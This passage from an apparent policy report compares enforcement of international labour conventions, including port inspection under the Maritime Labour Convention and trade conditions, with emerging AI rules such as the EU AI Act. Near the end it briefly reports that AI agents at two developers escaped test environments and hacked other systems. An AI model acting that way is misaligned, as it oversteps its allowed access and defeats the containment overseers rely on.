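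The ILO constitution allows such disputes to be referred to the International Court of Justice. The Governing Body did so in November 2023, at the request of the workers' group and with the support of 36 governments. *In landmark opinion, ICJ upholds right to strike under ILO convention* (Raja, 2026) reports that this was only the second time the ILO had asked a court to interpret a convention. The first, in 1932, concerned night work by women. Governments could have used the same procedure in the 1920s, when Britain and France were arguing about overtime under the hours convention, but they chose to negotiate.

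On 21 May 2026 the court held by 10 votes to 4 that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The convention lets unions organise their "activities" to defend their members' interests, and the judges thought the ordinary meaning of that word covered strikes. They found the drafting history inconclusive. Most states had accepted the experts' reading, but enough had objected that the court could not say the parties agreed on it. The court still gave weight to the long-held view of the ILO's supervisors, which confirmed its own reading.

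UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* reports that two of the dissenting judges thought the majority had gone beyond what states had accepted. Peter Tomka said the convention protected the formation, autonomy and internal running of organisations, not particular forms of economic action. Xue Hanqin called the opinion "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation".

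The opinion is not binding, and the court expressly left the scope and conditions of the right undecided. It did not say, for example, whether a government may forbid hospital staff to strike, so employers and experts can still dispute this. The Governing Body was due in November 2026 to consider what to do next.

National practice is far from the court's reading. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) cites an International Trade Union Confederation count of 131 countries, 87 per cent of those surveyed, that restricted or prohibited strikes in 2025. Some of those restrictions may be compatible with the convention, since nobody has settled its limits.

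The employers' objection still raises a difficulty. India has not ratified Convention No. 87, partly because its rules restrict strikes by public employees. If supervisors can find new duties in an old text, other cautious governments may also refuse to ratify. But if supervisors can't interpret the text at all, each government will decide for itself what it promised. A treaty that required "adequate" testing of AI models would raise this problem almost immediately, and its members could not wait 14 years for a court to settle the meaning, as the ILO did after 2012.

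### Whether ratification improves practice

If supervision works, countries should treat workers better after they ratify, but the evidence is mixed. Peksen and Blanton's 2017 study linked ratification of the core conventions with less respect for workers' rights. But Ma (2024), in *Reporting Compliance*, cites 1990s work by Strang and Chang and by the economist Dani Rodrik in which wages and welfare provision often rose after ratification. In more recent studies by Koliev and colleagues, public criticism by the ILO was associated with greater respect for labour rights.

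These results are hard to interpret because countries choose whether to ratify. Suppose researchers give each of 100 countries a score out of 10 for workers' rights. Without the convention, half would score 8 and half 4. Ratifying adds one point to a country's score.

| Who ratifies | Average score of ratifiers | Average score of the rest | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 good performers and 40 poor ones | 6.3 | 7.0 | −0.7 | +1 |
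| 40 good performers and 20 poor ones | 7.7 | 5.0 | +2.7 | +1 |

Ratification looks harmful if poor performers are more eager to ratify, and much more effective than it is if good performers are more eager. Some states ratify before they comply, as the Bahamas did with Convention No. 155, while others comply first, as France did.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing each country with its own past. But a new government may lift restrictions on unions and ratify a convention as part of the same reform, and then researchers cannot tell whether the treaty added anything. Ratification can also make a country's record look worse, because the extra reports and complaints may expose hidden abuses.

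A convention can also affect countries that have not joined it. The Berne treaty on matches, for example, influenced British law before Britain joined. If a convention raises standards everywhere, comparing members with non-members will miss some or all of its effect. Son (2023), in *Do international treaties have an impact only on ratifying States?*, examines whether the ILO's maternity protection conventions affected non-members, using data from 160 countries between 1883 and 2018.

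Ma tried to avoid some of these difficulties by comparing routine reporting with complaints within the ILO. The study used ratification records and more than 3,000 freedom of association complaints, covering 177 member states between 1985 and 2012. Countries subject to routine reporting improved their laws and policies on union rights, but not their behaviour. Countries that faced complaints improved both, including how they treated unions and labour activists.

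Ma's explanation is that unions know what a government leaves out of its own report. They can contradict its claims, and their evidence lets the ILO give more specific advice. This is plausible, and it suggests that employees of AI developers should be able to give evidence to whoever supervises an AI treaty.

Complaints do not arrive at random either. Unions may complain when conditions are unusually bad, and some improvement might have followed even without a complaint. They also have to be free enough to complain. When Belarus dissolved its independent unions, the ILO lost many of the people best able to tell it what was happening there.

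## Enforcement through trade and ports

The ILO cannot close a market to a state that breaks a convention, but other states can, and they can also inspect that state's ships in port. A government that ignores ILO criticism may still adopt a rule to keep its access to export markets.

### Adding a penalty to the model

In the adoption model, a country loses trade if it adopts a rule before its rivals. Now suppose that states which apply the rule also penalise those that do not, for example by taxing their exports or delaying their ships. Let t be what a country would pay for staying out if every other state applied the rule. If only a share q of them do, it pays tq, so it adopts when

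b − c − d(1 − q) > −tq

Solving for q gives a new adoption threshold:

q* = (c + d − b)/(d + t)

The unwilling country had b = 3, c = 4 and d = 5. Without a penalty, its threshold was 6/5, so it would not adopt even if every other country did. A penalty of t = 4 lowers the threshold to 6/9, so the country adopts once two-thirds of the others have. The waiting country, with b = 6, needs only a third of the others to adopt first, instead of 60 per cent.

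The penalty has to be larger than c − b, which is 1 for the unwilling country. With a smaller penalty, that country would stay out even if all the others had adopted the rule. Some states still have to adopt the rule first, because until they do, there is nobody to impose the penalty.

The formula also assumes that a country's rivals are its customers, but they are often different countries. Cambodia, for example, competes with Vietnam but sells to the United States. If one dominant customer imposed the whole penalty of 4 from the start, the unwilling country would adopt once 40 per cent of its rivals had. With a penalty above 6, it would adopt even if none of them had.

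### How the Maritime Labour Convention works

Shipping was an unpromising industry for strict labour rules. In 1920 British shipowners told the ILO that the proposed limits on hours at sea could "ruin the shipping trade", according to Bramley's history for the seafarers' union Nautilus. Delegates voted 48 to 25 for a draft based on a 48-hour week, one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Between 1936 and 1958 the ILO adopted four conventions on hours and crewing at sea, but none came into force.

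A ship can also change countries much more easily than a factory can. The labour law on board is mainly that of the flag state, the country where the owner registered the ship. Many owners register their ships abroad, often in a country with low fees and light supervision, which critics call a flag of convenience. If one flag state alone raised its standards, owners could re-register their ships elsewhere.

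The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 deals with this by giving ports a role in enforcement. It replaced 36 earlier conventions and a protocol with a single text on contracts, pay, rest, cabins, food, medical care and the journey home. The text combines binding standards with non-binding guidance (Centre for International Law, *2006 Maritime Labour Convention*, 2006). A state may use different measures if it satisfies itself that they are equivalent.

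The flag state inspects its own ships first and issues a maritime labour certificate, which larger ships on international voyages must carry. An inspector in a foreign port can ask to see it and, if the papers are in order, will normally look no further. The inspector can examine the ship in more detail if there are clear grounds to suspect a breach, someone complains, or the owner seems to have changed flags to avoid the rules. The port can hold the ship until the owner deals with a serious breach.

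Ports must also apply the principle of no more favourable treatment, which means inspecting ships from states that have not ratified the convention at least as strictly as ships from states that have. Ships from non-ratifying states have no certificate that a foreign inspector must accept, so they may well face longer inspections and expensive delays.

In the model, port inspection adds a penalty and also lowers d, because ships from laxer countries have to meet the same standard in foreign ports. Banning imports of matches made with phosphorus protected British manufacturers in a similar way, but with ships, inspectors can also examine the whole workplace. AI models do not pass through ports, so an AI treaty would need another point of control, such as access to chips or cloud services.

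The drafters also avoided leaving an early ratifier on its own. To take effect, this convention needed 30 ratifications instead of the usual two, from states with at least a third of the world's gross shipping tonnage. The rule worked rather like a conditional ratification, but it did not depend on any particular country, so no single state could block the convention as Britain or Germany could block France's ratification of the hours convention.

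Liberia, the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas, Panama and Norway had supplied the necessary tonnage by 2009. The first four are flags of convenience. Their ships call at ports all over the world and would have faced inspection even without ratification, so ratifying probably helped these states keep their customers. The 30th state ratified in August 2012, according to the ILO's *Milestone Ratifications of Seafarers’ Labor Rights Charter* (2012), and the convention took effect a year later. Cargo Insights reported that by early 2026 it had 112 ratifications, covering 96.6 per cent of the world fleet.

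The detailed rules are easier to update than those of most conventions. A committee of governments, shipowners and seafarers can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority that includes at least half the voting power of each group. The ILO conference must then approve it, also by two-thirds. Ratifying states then normally have two years to object, and silence counts as acceptance. The amendment fails only if more than 40 per cent of ratifying states object and those objecting hold at least 40 per cent of all ratifying states' combined tonnage.

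Going by the dates in i-law's *Maritime Labour Convention, 2006, as amended*, the amendments of 2014, 2016 and 2018 each took about two years and seven months from approval to entry into force. That is slow for AI, but much faster than asking every parliament to ratify a new treaty. If a state refuses an amendment, other states need not accept its certificates on that subject.

Shipowners have come to support the convention. In February 2026 their international association celebrated the convention's 20th anniversary in a joint statement with the ILO and the main union federation (The Maritime Executive, *ILO, ICS and ITF Celebrate 20th Anniversary of Maritime Labor Convention*, 2026). Responsible owners have a commercial reason to support it. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, says in *MLC at 20* (2026) that the convention has reduced unfair competition from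 ships with poor conditions.

### What port inspectors find

Ports compete for business too, and a strict port might lose ships to a lax one nearby. Maritime authorities therefore work in regional groups with common procedures and shared records. One such group, the Paris MoU, covers Canada and most of coastal Europe. In 2025 its members carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships in 688 of them (4.18 per cent) and banned ships from their ports 19 times (Paris MoU, *Port State Control*, 2026). Members of the Tokyo MOU, its Asia-Pacific counterpart, carried out a record 35,546 inspections that year (*Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*).

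These inspections also cover fire safety, pollution and navigation. About a fifth of the 51,797 faults that inspectors recorded in the Paris region came under the Maritime Labour Convention.

The Paris MoU's *Report of the 2024 Concentrated Inspection Campaign (CIC) on Crew wages* (2025) covers 3,863 ships inspected from September to November 2024. Crews received their wages at least monthly on 99.7 per cent of the ships. On 2.8 per cent, the contracts left out something that the convention requires. Inspectors detained 30 ships, or 0.78 per cent, for faults related to the campaign.

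Those are good results, but they also suggest that ordinary inspections miss a lot. Inspectors recorded 82 wage faults, up from 23 in the same months of 2023, and 317 contract faults, up from 139. Conditions are unlikely to have worsened that much in a year. The inspectors were looking harder, and they do not normally have to check contracts in an initial inspection.

The campaign found no pattern according to whether a ship's flag state had ratified the convention. This is what one would expect if ports treat all ships alike, although 30 detentions are too few to rule out a real difference. Detention rates for all causes do vary enormously between flags:

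| Flag | Ratified | Inspections in the Paris region, 2025 | Inspections leading to detention | Ships abandoned worldwide, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2009 | 548 | 1.8% | At most 11 |
| Liberia | 2006 | 2,221 | 4.7% | 17 |
| Panama | 2009 | 1,891 | 5.4% | 68 |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 2012 | 164 | 14.0% | 40 |
| Tanzania | 2019 | 85 | 28.2% | 41 |
| Cameroon | Not by late 2024 | 35 | 34.3% | 12 |

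Tanzania had ratified the convention and Cameroon had not, but ports detained ships from both at several times the average rate. A certificate from a flag state that hardly inspects its ships is weak evidence of the conditions on board.

### Abandoned crews and false records

The last column of the table comes from *Seafarer abandonment crisis* (2026) by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF). The ITF counts a crew as abandoned if the owner fails to pay for their journey home, leaves them without basic support or cuts ties with them, which includes not paying them for at least two months. In 2025 it counted 6,223 abandoned seafarers on 410 ships, up from 312 ships in 2024 and 20 in 2016. Better reporting may explain part of the rise, but probably not all.

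Ships under flags of convenience made up 82 per cent of the abandoned ships but only about 30 per cent of the world's merchant fleet. On those figures, they were about ten times as likely to be abandoned as other ships. The ITF, which has campaigned against these flags since 1948, decides which countries count as flags of convenience. The flags may also attract old ships and struggling owners, which could explain part of the difference.

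Since its 2014 amendments took effect, the convention has required owners to carry insurance or a similar guarantee that covers an abandoned crew's food, journey home and up to four months' wages. But the ITF could not name an insurer for 192 of the 410 ships. Even an insured crew may have to wait. A seafarer stuck off Nigeria on the *Eleen Armonia* told the ITF that the ship's insurer had promised to help after two months without wages, then said it was waiting for permission from the company. Abandoned crews were owed $25.8 million in 2025, of which the ITF recovered $16.5 million.

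Enforcement also depends on where a ship goes. Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates had the most abandonments in 2025, and the report on the 2024 campaign lists neither as a party to the convention. The Paris MoU warns that some substandard ships pass through its members' waters without calling at a port, so its inspectors never board them. Many of these ships belong to the "shadow fleet", which carries sanctioned oil and often hides who owns it. Euronews (2026) reports that ships with hidden owners and poor insurance are increasingly involved in abandonments. Owners can also invent a registration, known as a false flag, which worries authorities in both regions.

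Working hours are hard to check even on a ship in port. The convention lets a state set a minimum of ten hours' rest in any 24, and crews must keep records of their rest. But an inspector can't see the work done before the ship arrived, only the records. Researchers at the World Maritime University reported in 2020 that seafarers widely adjusted their records to show compliance. Captains have a reason to allow this, because recording a breach may get the ship into trouble and hiding it probably will not.

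### A treaty about migrants and inspectors

A customs officer cannot check the conditions in which most exported goods were made, because the workplaces remain in the exporting country. AI testing raises the same problem, because a chatbot's answers do not show how carefully its developer tested it.

Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) also note in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* that world trade rules generally do not let a country discriminate against imports because of how they were made, unless prisoners made them. In 1996 developing countries kept broader labour conditions out of those rules, arguing that rich countries would use such conditions to protect their own industries. Governments have therefore tended to attach labour conditions to benefits they were free to withhold.

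An early example used the treatment of migrants instead of trade. In April 1904 France and Italy signed what historians often call the first bilateral labour treaty. About 300,000 Italians lived in France, and Italy wanted those who worked there to have better access to savings, pensions and accident compensation. France wanted Italy to enforce its rules on women's and children's work more strictly, because Italian employers competed with French ones. Italy promised to build up a labour inspectorate. Either country could end the treaty with a year's notice if the other failed to enforce its laws on such work.

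Italy appointed a few inspectors in 1906 and established a permanent inspectorate in 1912. That was slow, and Italian reformers had wanted inspectors anyway, but the 1904 treaty with France gave their government an extra reason to provide them, because France had something Italy wanted and could take it away. When the two countries conditionally ratified the hours convention in the 1920s, neither offered the other anything except its own ratification.

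The United States began to attach labour conditions to trade more systematically in 1984, when Congress made low tariffs for developing countries depend partly on workers' rights. By 2000, according to Greenhill and colleagues, it had carried out about 100 reviews involving 42 countries. It suspended the low tariffs for 13 of them and kept another 17 under continuing review.

### Cambodia's larger quotas

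In 1999 the United States used a reward rather than a threat to encourage Cambodia's factories to comply with labour law. At the time, quotas limited how much clothing most developing countries could sell to America. A new textile agreement let Cambodia earn a quota increase of up to 14 per cent a year if its factories substantially complied, and a later extension raised the maximum to 18 per cent.

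ILO monitors inspected the factories and published what they found, eventually naming those that had not fixed their problems. The reward depended on the whole industry's record, so one bad factory could reduce the others' sales. The Cambodian government therefore allowed only factories that accepted monitoring to export under the quota.

The incentive was strong because textiles and clothing brought in 80 per cent of Cambodia's export earnings. Greenhill and colleagues cite studies that found union rights and working conditions were well respected, though some factories still broke the law. Several American companies bought more from Cambodia because of the programme. Employment in the industry roughly tripled between 1998 and 2004 to about 270,000, but it was already growing quickly, and larger quotas would have increased it even without the labour conditions.

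The reward ended with the worldwide quota system on 1 January 2005. The industry kept growing until the financial crisis of 2008, though many people had expected it to shrink. Temporary American and European limits on Chinese clothing helped, and some buyers still valued the ILO's inspections. Cambodia kept the monitoring compulsory for exporters. In the model, the quota bonus had raised b. By the time the bonus disappeared, many factories had already paid part of c by installing ventilation or setting up proper payrolls, so returning to their old practices would have saved them less.

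Pressure on the factories weakened when the ILO stopped naming individual factories in its public reports at the end of 2006, a practice it did not resume until 2014. Compliance seems to have improved more slowly during that time, but it did not collapse. Union rights remained more fragile. In January 2014 security forces killed at least four people during a garment workers' strike over pay. In 2020 the European Union withdrew duty-free access for about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to it because of violations of political and labour rights, but the government did not give way. Rewarding safer factories had worked much better than a penalty meant to loosen the government's hold on power.

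### Penalties for single factories in Mexico

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since July 2020, allows penalties against a single factory. Under its rapid response mechanism, a union or worker can tell the American government that a Mexican factory is denying its workers the right to organise or bargain. If the American government finds the evidence good enough, it asks Mexico to review the case. Mexico has ten days to agree to the review and 45 days to finish it.

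The United States can meanwhile delay the final settlement of customs duties on the factory's goods, which leaves the owner unsure how much duty it will owe. If the governments disagree, a panel can examine the case and ask to visit the factory. The final penalties include loss of tariff preferences and, for repeat offenders, refusal of entry for their goods.

The first case concerned a General Motors plant in Silao with about 6,000 workers. In April 2021 Mexican officials stopped a vote on the existing union contract after ballots had been destroyed, and the United States invoked the mechanism in May. Workers rejected the contract in a new vote that August. In February 2022 an independent union won 4,192 of the 5,389 votes cast, and in May it negotiated an 8.5 per cent pay rise.

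That took a year, compared with 12 years for Myanmar's new village laws. The comparison makes the mechanism look more effective than it was, because Mexico had already passed a labour reform in 2019 that required such votes. The Mexican government was also often willing to enforce the law against a factory, while Myanmar's generals were themselves using forced labour.

The United States had invoked the mechanism more than 30 times by early 2025. Most cases concluded by then ended in an agreed remedy, such as a new vote or the reinstatement of dismissed workers, rather than tariffs. The threat of tariffs works partly because it targets the company that can fix the problem and leaves other exporters' access to the American market intact. But the mechanism covers only union rights and does not apply to workshops unconnected to traded goods.

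### The boycott of Uzbek cotton

Uzbekistan's government used to send more than a million people, including teachers, nurses and schoolchildren, to the cotton fields each autumn. A coalition of unions, investors and human rights groups organised a boycott, and more than 300 clothing brands and retailers pledged not to knowingly use Uzbek cotton.

The ILO began to monitor the Uzbek harvest for child labour in 2013. In 2015 it began to monitor for forced labour too, under an agreement with the World Bank, which was lending to the country's agriculture. Human rights groups distrusted the early results because officials and state-backed unions took part in the monitoring. Local activists kept their own records, often at considerable risk.

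The government had largely stopped sending younger children by the time the monitoring began. The larger change came after President Karimov died in 2016 and his successor decided to open up the economy. The ILO estimated that 336,000 people picked cotton under coercion in 2017, 170,000 in 2018 and 102,000 in 2019. For 2021, it estimated that about 1 per cent of pickers were coerced and found that systematic forced labour had ended. Independent monitors also found no systematic, government-imposed forced labour in that harvest. The coalition called off the boycott in March 2022.

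Uzbekistan's change of president probably mattered most. But the new government also wanted to sell yarn and clothing to Western brands, and the boycott hindered this. The monitors gave those brands evidence that conditions had changed, so the government had a way to get the boycott lifted. Neighbouring Turkmenistan faced a similar boycott and, from 2018, an American import ban, but it kept sending public employees to pick cotton. Outside pressure seems to have helped a government that had its own reasons to reform.

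### Whether exporters take on their customers' standards

Importing countries may also spread their labour standards without making them a formal condition of trade. Greenhill and colleagues call this a "California effect", because carmakers elsewhere adopted California's strict exhaust limits to keep selling there. They looked for it in 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002, scoring each country's labour laws from 0 to 28.5 and its practices from 0 to 27.5, based on reports of 37 types of union-rights violation. They then averaged the scores of the countries that bought each country's exports, weighted by how much each bought.

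When the countries that bought a country's exports scored one point higher on labour law, its own score was about 0.3 points higher three years later. If their average score rose from 20 to 24, for example, its own would rise by about 1.2 points, or half a standard deviation. The effect on labour practices was less than half as large and statistically significant only after three years. A country's total trade had no significant effect on its laws or practices.

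The study also found that trade agreements that made trade conditional on human rights were associated with better labour laws in two of the three versions of the analysis, but not with better practice. This resembles Ma's finding that routine reporting to the ILO improved laws but not behaviour. Agreements with unenforceable human rights promises were associated with worse practice a year later, perhaps because abusive governments preferred them.

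The results depend heavily on comparisons between countries. When the researchers looked only at changes within each country, they found significant effects only if they left out income and population. Countries with strict customers may therefore differ from others in ways that the study did not capture. Strict customers also do not always have much influence. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of Congo sold 68 per cent of its exports to Belgium. Its customers' labour laws scored 27.4 on average, but its own scored only 10.25.

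### Protection for whom?

Developing countries have good reason to suspect protectionism. Greenhill and colleagues note that campaigns against imports made in poor working conditions can unite human rights groups with unions and manufacturers that want less foreign competition. American unions supported the trade conditions for both Cambodia and Mexico. But the workers at Silao got a union they had chosen, so a selfish motive does not make a trade condition bad for foreign workers.

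A more useful test is whether the country imposing a condition also accepts it. The Maritime Labour Convention does well, because a German inspector can board a Tanzanian ship and a Tanzanian inspector can board a German one. The Mexican mechanism does badly, because an American factory can be challenged only if it is already under an enforced order from the US labour relations board. In practice, almost all the pressure falls on Mexican factories.

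Trade conditions can also hurt the people they are meant to help, as the dismissals of children from Bangladeshi garment factories showed. Cambodia's quota bonus avoided much of that danger because better working conditions brought more orders and jobs. But the bonus was valuable only because other countries faced tight quotas, and some of Cambodia's extra sales probably replaced theirs. Penalising a single factory is safer for the rest of the industry, though that factory's workers may lose their jobs if the owner closes it rather than comply.

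### Other buyers

A penalty loses force if the exporter can sell elsewhere. Suppose the unwilling country can replace a share s of what it would lose, so that the real penalty is t(1 − s). With t = 4, the threshold rises as it finds new buyers:

| Share of the loss replaced | Real penalty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.67 |
| Half | 2 | 0.86 |
| Three-quarters | 1 | 1.00 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.4 | 1.11 |

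If the country can replace more than three-quarters of the loss, it stays out whatever the others do. Uzbekistan could sell raw cotton to mills in China and Bangladesh, and a Western brand might then unknowingly buy shirts made from it. The boycott probably hurt more once Uzbekistan wanted to sell finished goods, since brands can more easily see where a shirt was sewn than where its cotton was grown.

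Ships have fewer ways to avoid enforcement, because most of the world's important ports inspect them. The shadow fleet avoids these inspections by serving buyers who accept the risk, and it would grow if a few large ports stopped inspecting.

### When large markets lose interest

Market pressure also works only if the importer is willing to use it. Greenhill and colleagues say that rich countries can raise standards abroad "provided they have the political will to do so". The American tariff preferences that led to about 100 labour reviews expired at the end of 2020, and Congress did not renew them for years. During that time, Washington could not threaten to withdraw them from a government that abused its workers. Myanmar, meanwhile, still had its European trade benefits in November 2026.

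Such decisions compete with a government's other interests. An importing country may need the exporter's minerals or its help against a rival, and its own shops and consumers may object to higher prices. A trade penalty normally requires ministers or legislators to confront those interests each time. A port inspector who finds a crew without proper contracts can act under rules the government accepted years before, without needing the cabinet to decide whether to risk a dispute over that ship.

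## The record so far of binding AI rules across borders

Hardly any binding cross-border rules cover frontier AI yet. As of December 2026, the first treaty written specifically for AI is not in force, and the most far-reaching law on frontier models comes from a single market, the European Union (EU). The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not accepted a common safety standard.

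The agreements with the most members are not binding. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) counts 193 countries supporting UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and 46 supporting the OECD's principles. Like an ILO recommendation, neither creates a legal duty for states or companies.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Countries outside Europe may also join the convention.

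A state that joins the convention must make sure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights and do not undermine democratic institutions. Its principles include transparency, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system seriously affects must be able to get information about it and challenge the result. States must also have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, including testing systems before their first use where appropriate. Each state must consider whether to ban some uses.

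The convention's supervision is light. Each state reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and it must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The convention has no equivalent of the ILO's commissions of inquiry.

The Council of Europe's AI convention lets governments either apply its principles directly to private companies that are not working for the state or deal with the risks from those companies through "other appropriate measures". The first three declarations, listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, already differ. Norway will apply the principles to companies, Ukraine chose other measures without naming any, and the EU will apply the principles through its own AI law. This choice works like a flexibility clause in a labour convention, except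 that it covers the companies that build nearly all frontier models.

Governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

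Very little of the convention therefore concerns frontier safety. It is aimed more at a benefits office that wrongly cuts off payments than at a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A government could read the duty to reduce risks broadly enough to cover such a model, since a biological attack would violate the right to life. But a government could comply fully without asking a developer for a safety case, and the convention puts no limit on how capable a model may be.

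### One ratification out of five

The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not itself a member of the Council of Europe.

In October 2026 the Dutch database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, but no other ratification. The convention cannot enter into force until at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four states had ratified at the end of October, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

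No EU country has signed separately. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, so the three necessary ratifications will probably come from that group. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed from outside the organisation, but China has not.

The AI convention has been slow to take effect, even by the standards of labour conventions. Greece and Romania brought the hours convention into force about 19 months after its adoption, whereas the AI convention has been open for signature for 27 months and is not yet in force. The comparison is a little unfair because an ILO convention needs only two ratifications, but the AI convention has only one, so it would not be in force under that rule either.

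Many governments may have delayed ratifying the convention because they had more urgent business. Fear of losing an AI race does not explain the delay well, since Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino have no frontier developers to protect and have not ratified either. Nor does any of the three declarations make a state's obligations depend on what its rivals do, whereas France's ratification of the hours convention did.

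The EU's ratification probably changed little for companies, because the EU had already passed the law through which it will apply the convention. France was in a similar position when it ratified the ILO's general safety convention.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force in August 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member states and binds companies as well as governments. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that it also covers providers outside the EU if the results of their systems affect people inside it. An American developer that dislikes the rules must therefore either follow them or stay out of the European market.

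Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document how they built and tested them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, its developer must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

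In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that explains one way to comply. A developer that signs its safety chapter must write a general safety framework and then a report on each model. The report, which is close to a safety case, must explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

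The first big cases may come soon. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The outcome may depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, the Commission can act against a developer that sells a dangerous model in Europe, but not against one whose unreleased model breaks into a company there.

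### Why Europe postponed part of the Act

The Act also has rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or controlling medical devices. Most of these were due to apply from August 2026, and the rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2027. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. It did not change the start dates of the rules for general-purpose models.

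In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, argued that competitiveness required a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Commission publicly refused, but that November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

The Commission gave mostly practical reasons for its proposal. The technical standards on how to comply were late, and some governments had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission argued that going ahead without them would raise costs and slow innovation. But it also presented the amendment as part of a broader effort to simplify EU law and make European businesses more competitive.

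Both reasons for the delay seem genuine. The bodies writing the standards had already missed a deadline in 2025. In the adoption model, missing standards raise c, the cost of applying the rule, whatever other countries do. Worry about American and Chinese rivals raises d, the trade a country expects to lose by moving first. The proposal does not separate the two, so we cannot tell from it whether the EU would have kept its original dates if its rivals had adopted similar rules.

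European companies had less reason to fear cheap imports, because foreign systems must meet the same rules to enter the EU. Britain's import ban gave its match makers the same protection. The European companies complained more that compliance would slow them down at home while their rivals grew quickly in less regulated markets.

The EU could change the AI Act's dates because the Act is its own law. In 1921 Belgium kept its eight-hour law out of a treaty partly so that it could still change the law. The EU kept that freedom even after ratifying the AI convention. In May it told the Council of Europe that it would apply the convention through the Act, and ten weeks later its amendment delayed part of the Act. The convention did not prevent this because it sets no dates for such rules and was not yet in force.

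### Whether the Act changes conduct outside Europe

A developer usually trains one model and sells it in many countries. If the Act makes the developer test that model more carefully, users in Brazil or India benefit too. In this respect a model is more like a ship, which carries the same cabins and lifeboats to every port, than a factory, which can run one production line to a higher standard for the customers who demand it.

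Most of the leading Western developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

But signing the code does not show that a company changed its practices. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety policies in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, before the Act entered into force. The code may mostly describe what these companies already did or planned to do. The Act could still make it harder for them to abandon those practices, especially now that the Commission can impose fines.

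Better evidence would be a test that a company introduced because of the Act and also used on models it did not sell in Europe. Public examples are hard to find. Companies can also treat Europe separately, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld from the EU a model that could interpret images. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, although the dispute was mainly about data protection.

The Act's effect on law elsewhere is uncertain too. California passed its own frontier AI law a few weeks after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, and the two overlap. But California legislators had been working on frontier safety since early 2024, and the governor vetoed a stricter bill that September.

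### American rules and the attempts to override them

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and the White House agreement with the developers is not a statute.

California is one of two US states that have gone further. Its law has applied since January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

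Unlike most of the other rules, California's law also covers some activity before a model's release. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They do not need the state's permission to train or use a model.

New York passed a similar law in December 2025, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It is due to apply from January 2027, so it has not been enforced yet.

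Federal politicians have tried to stop states from making such rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of broadband funding. The order could not repeal any state law by itself.

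Supporters of a federal override argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. They are using the fear of foreign competition to argue against rules that already exist. The conflict reverses what happened in Canada in the 1930s, when the national government ratified the hours convention but could not legislate for the provinces. In the United States, some states have legislated, while the national government resists both their laws and an international standard.

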